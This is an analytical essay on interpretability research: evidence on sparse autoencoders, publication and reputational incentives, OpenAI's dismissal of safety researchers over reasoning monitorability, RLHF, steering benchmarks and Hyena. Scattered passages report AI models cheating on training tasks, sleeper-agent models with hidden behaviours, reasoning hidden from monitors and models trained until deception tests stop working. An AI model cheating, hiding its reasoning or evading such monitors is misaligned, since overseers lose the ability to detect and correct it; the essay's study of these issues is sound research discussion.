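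Some of the new evidence makes the early enthusiasm look less justified. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at ICML 2026, reports tests on artificial data whose true features were known in advance. Three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of these features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore do well on reconstruction, the measure that so many papers had tried to improve, and still miss most of the true features. Artificial data may be harder or easier than data from a real model, whose true features nobody knows.

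Other evidence suggests that the first negative results underrated sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that a well-known steering comparison had relied on bad labels. They matched features to the topic tags that users add to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept only the best matches. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, autoencoders came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters, but still did worse than prompting. However, the method now relied on human labels, and part of its original appeal was that it needed none.

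*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), by researchers at Oxford, notes that not every autoencoder feature is interpretable or useful. It suggests that the field may need a different basis for describing what a model computes, or tools that let people question and edit models in ordinary language.

### Who followed and who stopped

Commercial demand is a poor explanation for the rise of sparse autoencoders. According to Amodei, interpretability still had no commercial value for Anthropic in 2023. Researchers elsewhere had other reasons to adopt the method. A student choosing a topic in the spring of 2024 could see that Anthropic's work impressed people, that code and trained autoencoders were free, and that well-known mentors would supervise her. Hardly anyone knew then whether the method beat a simple probe, because the large comparisons came about a year later.

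Researchers could improve sparse autoencoders within weeks and measure the improvement. Using them to make AI safer was much harder, and the field took a long time to notice the difference. This complicates the claim that interpretability is popular because it is tractable. Quick feedback attracts people to a topic, but whether it helps them depends on what it measures.

The retreat from sparse autoencoders came from the same kind of institution that had invested in them. Nanda's team had spent most of 2024 on autoencoders, supervised others who worked on them, and paid for an expensive public collection. It still published its negative results, along with its estimate that the field had invested too much in the method. If researchers only followed rewards, the team would probably have kept producing slightly better autoencoders, since conferences were still accepting papers on them.

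Its position also made stopping easier. Its researchers' salaries did not depend on one method, and they had other projects to move to, unlike a doctoral student halfway through a thesis on autoencoders. Smith and colleagues released their findings as notes that they did not think suited to a paper, which people who need publications can seldom do. But Kantamneni and colleagues got a mostly negative study into ICML, so careful work with negative results could still be published.

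The retreat may itself have been partly imitation. Garriga-Alonso places the turning point at Google DeepMind's announcement, although several critical results were already public. Researchers may have trusted evidence from less famous teams only after a leading team lost confidence in the method. Or they may have found the announcement convincing because it brought the scattered results together. Counting new autoencoder projects month by month around each negative result would help distinguish these explanations, and would require little more than the dates when people posted their work.

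Close relatives of sparse autoencoders, such as transcoders, remained in use after the retreat. A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse features to imitate a step of a model's computation, and Anthropic relies on transcoders for much of its work tracing models' reasoning. Smith and colleagues doubted that these would be a game-changer either. Anthropic has found interesting things with them, such as signs that a model plans its rhymes in advance, and many others in the field still follow Anthropic's researchers.

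## Reputational risk for companies, researchers and funders

Researchers who follow Anthropic's work can see only what the company chooses to publish. Before releasing a finding, a company considers competitors, customers and the risk of lawsuits. Researchers consider how employers and colleagues will react, and funders consider how a grant will look. These concerns can shape a field even when everything published is true, because they affect which subjects people study and which results they withhold.

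### What a company can safely publish

Competitors can copy little from a paper on how a model represents rhyme, and lawyers can find little in it to quote, but a paper explaining why a new model design works better would reveal a trade secret. In autumn 2026, Anthropic agreed to give staff of the assessor METR "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools. It told its employees to share information with them, except about model architectures (the layouts of its networks), because it thought these were likely to leak.

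Sharkey and colleagues list more efficient architectures among the possible benefits of interpretability research. If the research helped a company find one, the company would be especially unlikely to publish it. The lack of published examples is therefore weaker evidence than it looks against the claim that interpretability speeds up capabilities, though nobody has shown that secret examples exist.

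Companies sometimes publish unwelcome findings. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced released model, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model by reading its reasoning. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, an independent test found that Astra had 8.6 times better odds than the next best model of solving a reasoning task without writing any reasoning down. A company gains little by hiding what outsiders can measure. Outsiders can't measure the activations of a model whose weights are secret, so the pressure to disclose is weakest for interpretability findings.

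Sharkey and colleagues credit companies with significant advances in interpretability, but warn that companies publish more selectively than universities and often have financial conflicts of interest. Some of the review's contributors are company researchers, although the review includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect any one person's views.

Sharkey and colleagues' main example of misuse is the written evidence that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models in 2023. The firm claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the problem that nobody can follow the logic of AI models. Sharkey and colleagues call this false, describe the real progress as modest, and say that the claim served to lobby against regulation. They ask interpretability researchers to present their work carefully. Careful wording cannot fully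 prevent misuse, because a lobbyist can exaggerate an accurate paper and will not bear the consequences if a model later misbehaves.

### When the research page sells the product

In 2026 Anthropic published research on "emotion concepts" in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a page with a "Try Claude" button at the top. In *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, Moller takes the button as a sign that the industry no longer separates explaining a model from selling it.

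According to Moller, Anthropic claimed that Claude has internal representations of emotions such as fear and desperation, and that these affect its behavior. Researchers can test such a claim by steering these representations, but a positive result would not show that Claude feels anything or that Anthropic can control it.

Moller thinks readers also infer a second claim, that if Anthropic can find these representations, the model must be knowable and Anthropic must be the right company to trust with it. She sees the same pattern in earlier work on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviours that survive safety training. Anthropic first showed the public the danger, then offered a solution by publishing probes that could detect such models. She accepts that ordinary research programmes also develop this way.

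Moller's argument is about emphasis and tone, and she does not point to a particular result that Anthropic distorted. She also says there is no reason to deny that the work is scientifically meaningful. The button shows that research and sales share a page, but not that sales changed the research. Moller also has something to promote, since her essay ends by inviting readers to subscribe to her new publication on who gets to explain AI.

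Moller's point about access is stronger. An outside laboratory could look for emotion representations in a freely available model, but it could not check what Anthropic found inside Claude. She cites a study which found that researchers with limited access to models abandon questions that depend on a model's internals. A company's account of its own model can then go unchallenged because nobody else can test it. Letting outside researchers repeat a few published experiments on the original model would do more to settle such doubts than moving the button.

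### A subject that academics recognise

Academics can also damage their reputations by working on AI risk, because some of that work looks odd to their colleagues. To assess a proposal for controlling a superhuman agent, a reviewer first has to take the possibility of such an agent seriously, but a reviewer who thinks fears of catastrophe are silly can still check the experiments in a paper on probes. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, thought interpretability especially well suited to academic venues because it is less speculative than other safety work and overlaps with established fields.

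This affects who joins the field. In a comment on their post, an academic at the University of Melbourne described colleagues who regularly published at leading machine learning conferences. He expected that if he persuaded them to take up interpretability, they would do it because it was interesting or likely to be high status, and would drift towards dual-use topics. He still thought this would be better than their current work. Another commenter objected, comparing seeking prestige from capabilities researchers to "drinking from a poisoned well" because those researchers would give the most credit to work that helped them go faster.

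The Melbourne academic was predicting his colleagues' behavior from what he knew of them. If he was right, interpretability could grow quickly without company funding, and the researchers who joined would care less about the dangers that first made it popular among safety researchers.

One commenter thought that LessWrong gives people more credit than they deserve for being cautious about capabilities. A researcher who reports that an interpretability tool improved a model might therefore receive praise at a conference but criticism on the forum.

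Commenters also disagreed about Anthropic's interpretability team. One guessed that it was under heavy pressure to help the rest of the company improve its models. Another doubted that managers set targets for this and thought the team had almost complete freedom, with the company influencing it mainly through hiring and culture. The first then described a milder pressure, in which people want to do work that excites those around them, which at an AI company is often work that improves the models. Neither offered evidence. The milder pressure is plausible in any workplace, which also makes it hard to test.

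### The argument for keeping results private

Some safety researchers once thought that good interpretability work should stay private. Hobbhahn and Chan described how publishing it might speed up dangerous capabilities.

1. An attempt to make a network easier to understand could directly produce a better network. They knew of no case where this had happened.
2. A finding could inspire capabilities researchers. Two recent papers on model design had named Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, which their writers confirmed.
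3. Better tools could shorten the cycle of trial and error, for example by showing developers whether a model had learned a particular concept.

They suspected that interpretability tools would become useful for safety and for capabilities at the same rate, so the lack of harm so far might only mean that the tools were still poor. They also worried that if researchers published a good test for deception, companies might train their models against it until it stopped working, as happened in some of Goodfire's experiments three years later.

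Hobbhahn and Chan proposed matching the audience to the risk. A researcher could send a private document to a few trusted people, post on a safety forum, release a preprint or submit to a conference. They thought fundamental insights into how networks work needed the most caution. They saw little risk in probes and very little in finding another circuit.

Others wanted more secrecy. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses H3, a model design that drew on interpretability findings. The post doubted that H3 would bring advanced AI much closer, but took it as proof that understanding leads to capabilities and as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. Nate Soares, one of several people whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, thought that ideally a large community would share everything internally and little with the outside world.

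The objections were mostly practical. One commenter argued that because far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, an extra reader helps interpretability far more in relative terms. Another quoted the view that interpretability tools improve as other software does, through complaints and small changes from thousands of users. On that view, having models six months more advanced would be worth it if everyone could look inside them in five years. Stephen Casper, who was also consulted, thought that work too risky to publish was often not worth doing.

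Nanda thought what the field admires matters more than its publishing rules. He wanted interpretability researchers to gain status by understanding models rigorously, and said he would be sad if they gained it by making models better. He also thought newcomers worried far too much, since a beginner's first project was unlikely to advance anything.

The reluctance did not last. The newer community had begun submitting to conferences by the time of this debate, and in September 2025 the review by Sharkey and colleagues appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The early fears may have faded because no large capability gain followed, or because many who joined later had never shared them. Careers probably mattered too. Among the reasons to publish, Hobbhahn and Chan noted that academics depend on publications, newcomers need them to get noticed, and organisations use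 them to win legitimacy with grantmakers. Almost everyone involved stood to gain personally by publishing, while any harm from faster AI would be spread over the whole world.

Companies still keep secrets, but they choose what to withhold based on what a competitor could use. This overlaps with the older caution about dangerous findings, because a new insight into model design is both valuable and possibly dangerous. But Hobbhahn and Chan imagined trusted researchers in different organisations reading one another's private drafts, and a company guarding its designs has good reason to forbid that.

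### Who can afford a negative result?

Selective publishing distorts the evidence even if nobody lies. Suppose twenty groups each compare a new interpretability method with a simple one on a different task. The new method is better on four tasks and wins on two others by luck. If all six winning results are published but only two of the fourteen losing ones are, the method wins in six of the eight published papers. Readers would conclude that it is better on 75% of tasks, when it is better on only 20%.

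Critics cited by Sharkey and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have left out comparisons with other kinds of method and judged their tools by their own lenient standards. Leaving out the comparison is the easiest way to avoid a negative result, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that it misleads people who build on the work.

Google DeepMind's team risked less by publishing its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders than a doctoral student would have, and a start-up that sells the method would risk even more. One would therefore expect people with secure jobs to publish more negative results, but one laboratory's example cannot confirm this. A better test would follow a set of projects from the start and record each researcher's job, the result, and whether it was published.

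### The dismissals at OpenAI

Researchers who talk to outsiders can face worse consequences than an unpublished paper. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on keeping models' reasoning readable. Advanced models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it for signs of bad behaviour. Much of what investigators learned about the attack on Hugging Face came from such records.

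All three worried that this was becoming harder. Understanding AI describes one cause, a design called recurrent depth, in which the network sends information from later layers back to earlier ones. A model that passes through 100 layers twice may reason almost as well as one with 200 layers while using less memory. It also does more of its reasoning between written words, which leaves less for people to read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computation behind each word in the company's current models was at most twice as deep as in GPT-4. Safety researchers feared that later models would go further.

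The fullest account of what happened is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. In August Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide a model's reasoning. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He said OpenAI had also authorised him to talk about it with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and that he removed company secrets before sending it to Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Greenblatt was also working on.

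On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the story. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later the company dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

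| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and she reported the mistake within minutes |

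In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source for The Information and said its article had damaged their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits. They said they had followed the company's norms at the time, when OpenAI was still writing its rules for the METR investigation. On X, Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed him for raising concerns about monitoring.

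OpenAI denies this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement of 9 October, which says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI also referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" but did not describe it. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it agreed with the three about keeping models' reasoning readable. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email in itself, so it is unclear what the company did object to.

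Nobody outside the company can settle this on the public evidence. Disappearing messages to a suspected leaker would worry any employer, and OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of criticism before. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and glad that he was allowed to say so. But OpenAI has published no evidence that any of the three leaked anything, and the three say they never received a written explanation. Both sides could also be partly sincere, if the researchers believed they had permission and the company believed they had gone beyond it.

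Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The effect on other employees depends less on OpenAI's real reasons for the dismissals than on what those employees believe. Understanding AI points out that a company that had punished criticism would have a strong incentive to deny it, so the denial can't reassure staff much. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is not neutral, and this kind of fear is hard to measure from outside, but clear written rules on what employees may tell outside researchers would help whichever side is right. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI for such rules.

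OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo can publish. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that employees can talk to Apollo, but Apollo cannot publish information based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

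The three did not work mainly on activations, yet the episode suggests why interpretability may be a comfortable subject for a company employee. A researcher who finds an interesting feature in a finished model asks the company to change nothing, while one who wants to keep the model's reasoning readable may be asking it to give up a cheaper and more capable design and to get competitors to do the same. That requires arguing with executives and talking to outsiders. If written reasoning becomes less useful, companies will also need interpretability more. Understanding AI calls it the most promising alternative, although it has produced few practical ways of supervising models so far. One disputed case cannot show that employees choose their subjects to avoid conflict with their employer.

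### Do funders fear embarrassment?

Funders could have similar worries. A foundation may look foolish if it funds a strange theory of superhuman agents that fails, whereas a modest interpretability paper looks respectable even if nothing useful comes of it. There is little evidence that this fear narrows what funders support.

The public record mostly points to motives other than protecting reputation. When Open Philanthropy discouraged proposals on the nature of agency, it cited poor tractability and the possibility that its staff lacked expertise. The concern about expertise is close to a fear of embarrassment, since a grantmaker who cannot judge a theory may also worry about being fooled by it. But it is also a sensible reason to leave a subject to better-informed funders, and a funder anxious about its image might not have admitted that its staff could lack expertise.

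Hobbhahn and Chan remark that publications help organisations win legitimacy with grantmakers. If grantmakers rely on publications as a signal, they will tend to favour subjects that conferences already accept, whether because they fear looking foolish or because they have little other evidence to judge by.

Schmidt Sciences is a small counterexample. It commented on the review by Sharkey and colleagues at several stages, but the published version still says that interpretability has produced few tools that make the most advanced systems safer in practice. That is an awkward conclusion for a foundation that funds the field. Better evidence would have to come from funders' private notes on the proposals they rejected. A note calling a project promising but hard to defend in public would be direct evidence of the fear of reputational damage.

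## Whether the research has value beyond safety

Sharkey and colleagues concluded that interpretability has produced few tools that make advanced AI safer. It might still improve products, make models more capable or add to scientific knowledge. To judge such claims, one has to estimate the research's counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For example, a steering vector that makes a chatbot polite makes no counterfactual contribution if a sentence in the prompt works as well.

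### How a safety method made chatbots usable

RLHF has the strongest claim to commercial value. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed its modern form in 2017 as safety research. They worried that people can seldom write down exactly what they want, and that a system trained on a badly written goal could do harm. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do backflips without anyone having written a formula for one.

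OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that continued text well but often ignored instructions. It might answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. The training had four steps.

1. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The model wrote several answers to each new request, and people ranked them.
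3. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score r. The predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the same function as in the film-review probe. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give σ(1), or about 0.73.
4. Reinforcement learning pushed the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original.

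In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For the 175-billion-parameter version, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

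Critics say this research speeds up the industry. In a footnote to *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, plex disputes the common belief that making AI obedient slows companies down. Getting AI to do what people want is currently the fastest way for companies to grow, plex argues, and will remain so until they can profit from an economy of machines that does not serve people. On that view, companies have a financial incentive to make AI obedient now but may lose it when obedience matters most.

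RLHF clearly made products better, but it is uncertain how long companies would have taken to make similar improvements without it. In 2021, Google researchers showed that training a model on instructions and good answers, without any rankings, made it much better at following new instructions. OpenAI had also sold access to models similar to ChatGPT's for months before ChatGPT came out, with far less public attention, so the free and simple chat page deserves some of the credit for ChatGPT's popularity. Defending his work in 2023, Christiano argued that companies would have found a way to make models useful anyway, and that holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable the models already were, making later progress more of a shock.

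He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but he made a good point about hidden abilities. RLHF mostly makes it easier to use abilities a model has already learned. A commenter on plex's post likewise said that careful prompting can draw the dangerous abilities out of the original model. Still, most people do not prompt carefully, and investors responded to a product that everyone could use. Safety researchers probably brought the boom forward, though perhaps by months instead of years.

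Another commenter objected that obedience is the classic alignment problem. If so, any successful work on it would also have made a better product.

### Steering against a sentence in the prompt

The case for steering as a product is much weaker, and researchers have tested it directly. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma Scope. For each concept, a small OpenAI model wrote 72 answers that included the concept, and the researchers added 72 ordinary answers for contrast. Generating the examples for each concept cost less than a cent.

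They then gave each steered model everyday instructions, and a language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it addressed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), so a low grade on any one of the three pulls it down sharply. An answer graded 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. One that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question might get 2, 0 and 2, and score 0. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, picked the best on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half.

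The table gives averages for two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. They scored detection with the ranking measure that Smith and colleagues used, on which guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
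| LoReFT, which trains a small set of changes to activations | 0.741 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning the whole model (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | Not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method by Wu and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between two averages, as in the film-review example | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Direction from a probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

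Probes and differences between averages detected concepts very well but steered badly. A direction can correlate with a concept in the activations without much affecting what the model writes. Even the detection result is less impressive than it looks, because a program that only counted words scored 0.914.

Prompting also improved the most with model size. At one comparable layer, its score rose from 0.731 on the smaller model to 1.075 on the larger, while ReFT-r1's rose from 0.509 to 0.630. Larger models follow instructions better, so prompting may be harder to beat with steering in the models that companies sell.

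Interpretability researchers published this result themselves, though it was awkward for them. Christopher Potts and Atticus Geiger, whose interpretability work Open Philanthropy has supported, co-wrote *AxBench*. Open Philanthropy also helped pay for it, and Wu and colleagues thank Jake Mendel, now a programme officer there, for discussing its framing. The researchers had something to gain, since their new method performed best among those designed both to detect and to steer, but they reported that it did worse than prompting on average.

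### Attempts to close the gap

Some of the low scores are due to the test's design. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the feature labels, which a language model wrote, tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the concepts are often very fine-grained and are not organized by subject or level of detail. A company is more likely to want to change a chatbot's manner than to make it mention one narrow topic.

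According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), most features either respond to what a model reads or change what it writes, and only a few do both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the autoencoders' scores on the larger model. At one layer they beat every other activation-based method, and at the other they scored about 91% as high as the best one. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen described this kind of steering as "controlled" damage to the model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research.

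Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) made a more ambitious attempt in *Steer Like the LLM*, starting from the question of why prompting works. They had a model process the same answer with and without a steering prompt, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some words and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every word.

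Their method therefore learns when to steer. At each word it computes λ = max(0, w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, and w and b are learned during training. It then adds α·λ times the steering vector, where α is the overall strength. If α is 2 and w·h + b is 0.9 at some word, the method adds 1.8 times the vector. If w·h + b is −0.4, λ is 0 and the activations don't change.

The version that intervenes at every layer beat prompting on *AxBench*, by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller model and by 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger. The gain came from answers that included more of the concept, but on the smaller model the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the question.

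*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison, tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, among other things. Every activation-based method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall. On the smaller model, Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept grade more than prompting did (1.31 points against 0.96), but it also lowered the relevance of the answers more (0.48 points against 0.11).

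Yang and colleagues then gave the models requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, although the training data were in English. Prompting kept all of its overall benefit on the smaller model, and Heyman and Vandeputte's method kept 92%. The method that uses the difference between two averages kept less than half. The concept usually still appeared in the other languages, but the answers got worse in other ways.

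These results depend on giving equal weight to eleven kinds of side effect, and a developer who cares about only one of them might choose differently. Both models are also small and date from 2024. But the tests give little reason to expect steering to replace prompting when a prompt works.

Steering may still be worth having alongside a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte tested whether the larger Gemma model followed format rules, such as how many sections to write. A prompt alone succeeded 85.7% of the time, and adding their single-layer steering method raised this to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence, though some smaller models became less coherent. Developers can also turn the strength of steering up or down, which they can't do with a written instruction. Steering can also help where instructions don't work, as when Anthropic suppressed a model's awareness of being tested.

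The market for steering is smaller than one would expect from the number of papers on it. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so a business that uses a closed model through an API can prompt it but cannot add a steering vector unless the developer offers that option. The most likely customers are model developers and companies that run open-weight models.

### What Hyena borrowed from interpretability

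Whether interpretability makes models more capable is harder to test, because there is no rival method to compare it with. Most arguments refer to Hyena, the substitute for attention that plex cited. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) developed it to avoid the computation needed to compare every word with every other word. Doubling a text's length slightly more than doubles the computation Hyena needs, whereas it quadruples the computation attention needs.

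They borrowed two things from interpretability. One was some evidence, partly from Anthropic's work on induction heads, that language models use only a small part of what attention can do. The other was a set of simple tests. In a recall test, a model reads letters paired with numbers, such as "a 4, b 7, c 2", then sees "b" again and has to answer 7. Earlier substitutes for attention did badly on such tests, and Poli and colleagues used them to work out which properties of attention mattered:

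- The computation depends on the input, so the same layer can treat different texts differently.
- The number of parameters does not grow with the length of the text.
- Any word can affect any later word, however far apart they are.

They then designed Hyena to have all three. It alternates long convolutions, which mix information from across the whole text, with steps that multiply the result by numbers computed from the input.

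The borrowing was even more direct in H3, the design that Hyena builds on. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines H3, whose developers noticed that an earlier design was poor at recall and fixed this by adding another multiplication step and a short convolution.

In its own tests, Hyena was more than 50 percentage points more accurate than some earlier substitutes for attention on the hardest recall and reasoning tasks. A Hyena language model with 335 million parameters matched a transformer of the same size with 20% less training computation. At a length of about 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the Hyena step ran 100 times as fast as optimised attention. But GPT-3, then three years old, was about 500 times as large as that model, and designs that work at a small scale often lose their advantage at a large one.

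The tests also cover only part of what a language model does. *LOLAMEME* (2024) notes that they all involve learning from the text in front of the model, whereas real language also requires many memorised facts. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) proposed using such tests as "unit tests", the small checks that programmers run on each part of a program, and linked the scores to how well a design performs at larger sizes. If that link holds, a developer can reject weak designs without paying for large training runs.

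### Did such designs catch on?

Hyena proved useful in biology, where a single gene can be many thousands of letters long, though it did not replace attention in language models. Evo 2, a large DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, combines a descendant of Hyena with some attention. Mamba, a later alternative to attention and a better-known relative of H3, was also tested on an induction task, and several companies have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

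An early commenter on the H3 case study said that, as far as they knew, no capability advance credited to interpretability had contributed to a leading model or survived scaling up. That reassurance now looks dated, because designs related to H3 have since survived some scaling. Developers have not disclosed whether the most advanced closed models use anything similar.

Adoption of a design does not show that interpretability research made a difference, because engineers might have found an equally good design without it. Researchers tested neural networks on recall before anyone used the term "mechanistic interpretability", and the compute that attention requires gave companies a strong reason to look for alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design saves a company $20 million a year in training, and that engineers without any interpretability tests would have found an equally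 good one nine months later. The tests have then contributed $15 million in savings. If the engineers would have found it just as soon, the tests have contributed nothing.

This is roughly why one researcher in the discussion of plex's post said that interpretability had made no major counterfactual contribution to capabilities. He gave little weight to papers that introduce a technique, because most techniques that look good at first turn out not to matter. He assumed that new substitutes for attention were bad until proven otherwise. In 2024 he also doubted that steering with sparse autoencoders worked better than other steering methods, and *AxBench* supported his doubt a few months later.

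### An influence that is hard to trace

Critics of this standard think it misses influence like Olah's, which may have improved many decisions without anyone citing it. plex asked how sure the sceptic was that he would know if interpretability had contributed to a training improvement. He might not know, because companies do not publish their best training methods.

The sceptic thought that the most important intuitions about training came from elsewhere, though he said he could not go into detail. He added that trying to understand mechanisms had historically done worse than other research strategies, but that this might change as the understanding improved. Other researchers have pointed to a small success from 2016, an analysis that explained why image generators produced checkerboard patterns and suggested a simple fix. The analysis was useful but did little to bring dangerous AI closer.

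The H3 commenter who had seen no lasting capability gains also warned that so few advances of any kind last that we can learn little from each case, and that a single lasting one inspired by interpretability could have a very large effect. The lack of such gains so far is therefore weak reassurance. Another complaint was that researchers had by then used interpretability for capabilities more often, and in better papers, than for alignment. That would be a serious charge against a field that describes itself as safety research, though some of the difference may come from what is easy to publish, since anyone can test a new design on a benchmark and there is no agreed benchmark for alignment.

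The strongest new evidence from 2026 is Goodfire's training experiment, in which a penalty from a probe kept a model from cheating. The resulting models also solved more chess puzzles honestly than the original model did, so in that setting an interpretability tool helped produce a more capable model. But the cheating depended on a file that a real developer could have locked. The method will clearly make a difference when it prevents cheating that developers cannot block more easily.

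### Reading what a model knows about DNA and chess

Interpretability could also be valuable as science, if a model has learned something from data that people have not yet noticed. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute made an early attempt at this with Evo 2, a model trained on trillions of letters of genetic code to predict DNA, without labels for what any stretch of it does. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and looked for features that matched known biology.

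In a model trained on DNA, researchers found features for the boundaries between the parts of a gene that code for protein and the parts that cells cut out, and others for elements of protein structure. One feature responded both to viral DNA embedded in a bacterium's genome and to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep from past infections, which suggests that the model had linked the two. The researchers checked features against labels that biologists had already attached to genomes, and used some of the features to mark genes in woolly mammoth DNA.

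This check is better evidence that the tool works than that it has discovered anything. If a feature matches the annotations, biologists already knew what it represents, and they have other software for finding genes. A feature that matches none of them might be new biology or noise, and only a laboratory experiment can distinguish the two. Interpretability adds value when it helps researchers choose which experiment to do, which is the kind of task for which Peng and colleagues recommended autoencoders.

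A study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, went further and tested whether people could learn from what the researchers found. The researchers extracted concepts from the program's activations, then kept those that differed from the play in human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn. Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and then solved more puzzles of the same kind. The sample was small, and the players might have improved by studying strong moves without any interpretability research. Still, the study tested the concepts on people who had not helped to find them. Tom McGrath, now Goodfire's chief scientist, was one of the researchers.

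### Potts's answers to the sceptics

Potts wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised in August 2025. He answers several kinds of sceptic, and his replies vary in strength.

Potts rejects the view that good models are too complex for anyone to understand. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up on. Networks are certainly easier to experiment on, since a researcher can change one activation and run the same input again. But people built the training process and did not choose the weights, so having built a network helps them understand it less than he implies.

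Potts thinks that saying AI is engineering and can progress by trial and error is like epidemiologists saying they don't need genetics. He accepts that a cautious person might not want to invest too much in analysis yet, but says such a person should hope that somebody else will. This is a good argument for funding some interpretability research, but not for any particular amount.

Potts disputes the claim that interpretability has not improved models, and gives several examples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for seeing what an image classifier responds to, which helped them find a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads led to H3 and a similar design called BASED. Researchers also found that vision models needed extra tokens as scratch space, and adding them helped. Potts also counts the informal study of attention by people across the field, because he thinks all major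 innovations come from analysing how networks behave. Under a definition that wide, interpretability has almost certainly been useful, but that doesn't support the case for the structured research that funders and fellowships pay for. The specific examples are better evidence, but they have the same weakness as Hyena, because nobody knows how soon others would have found the improvements.

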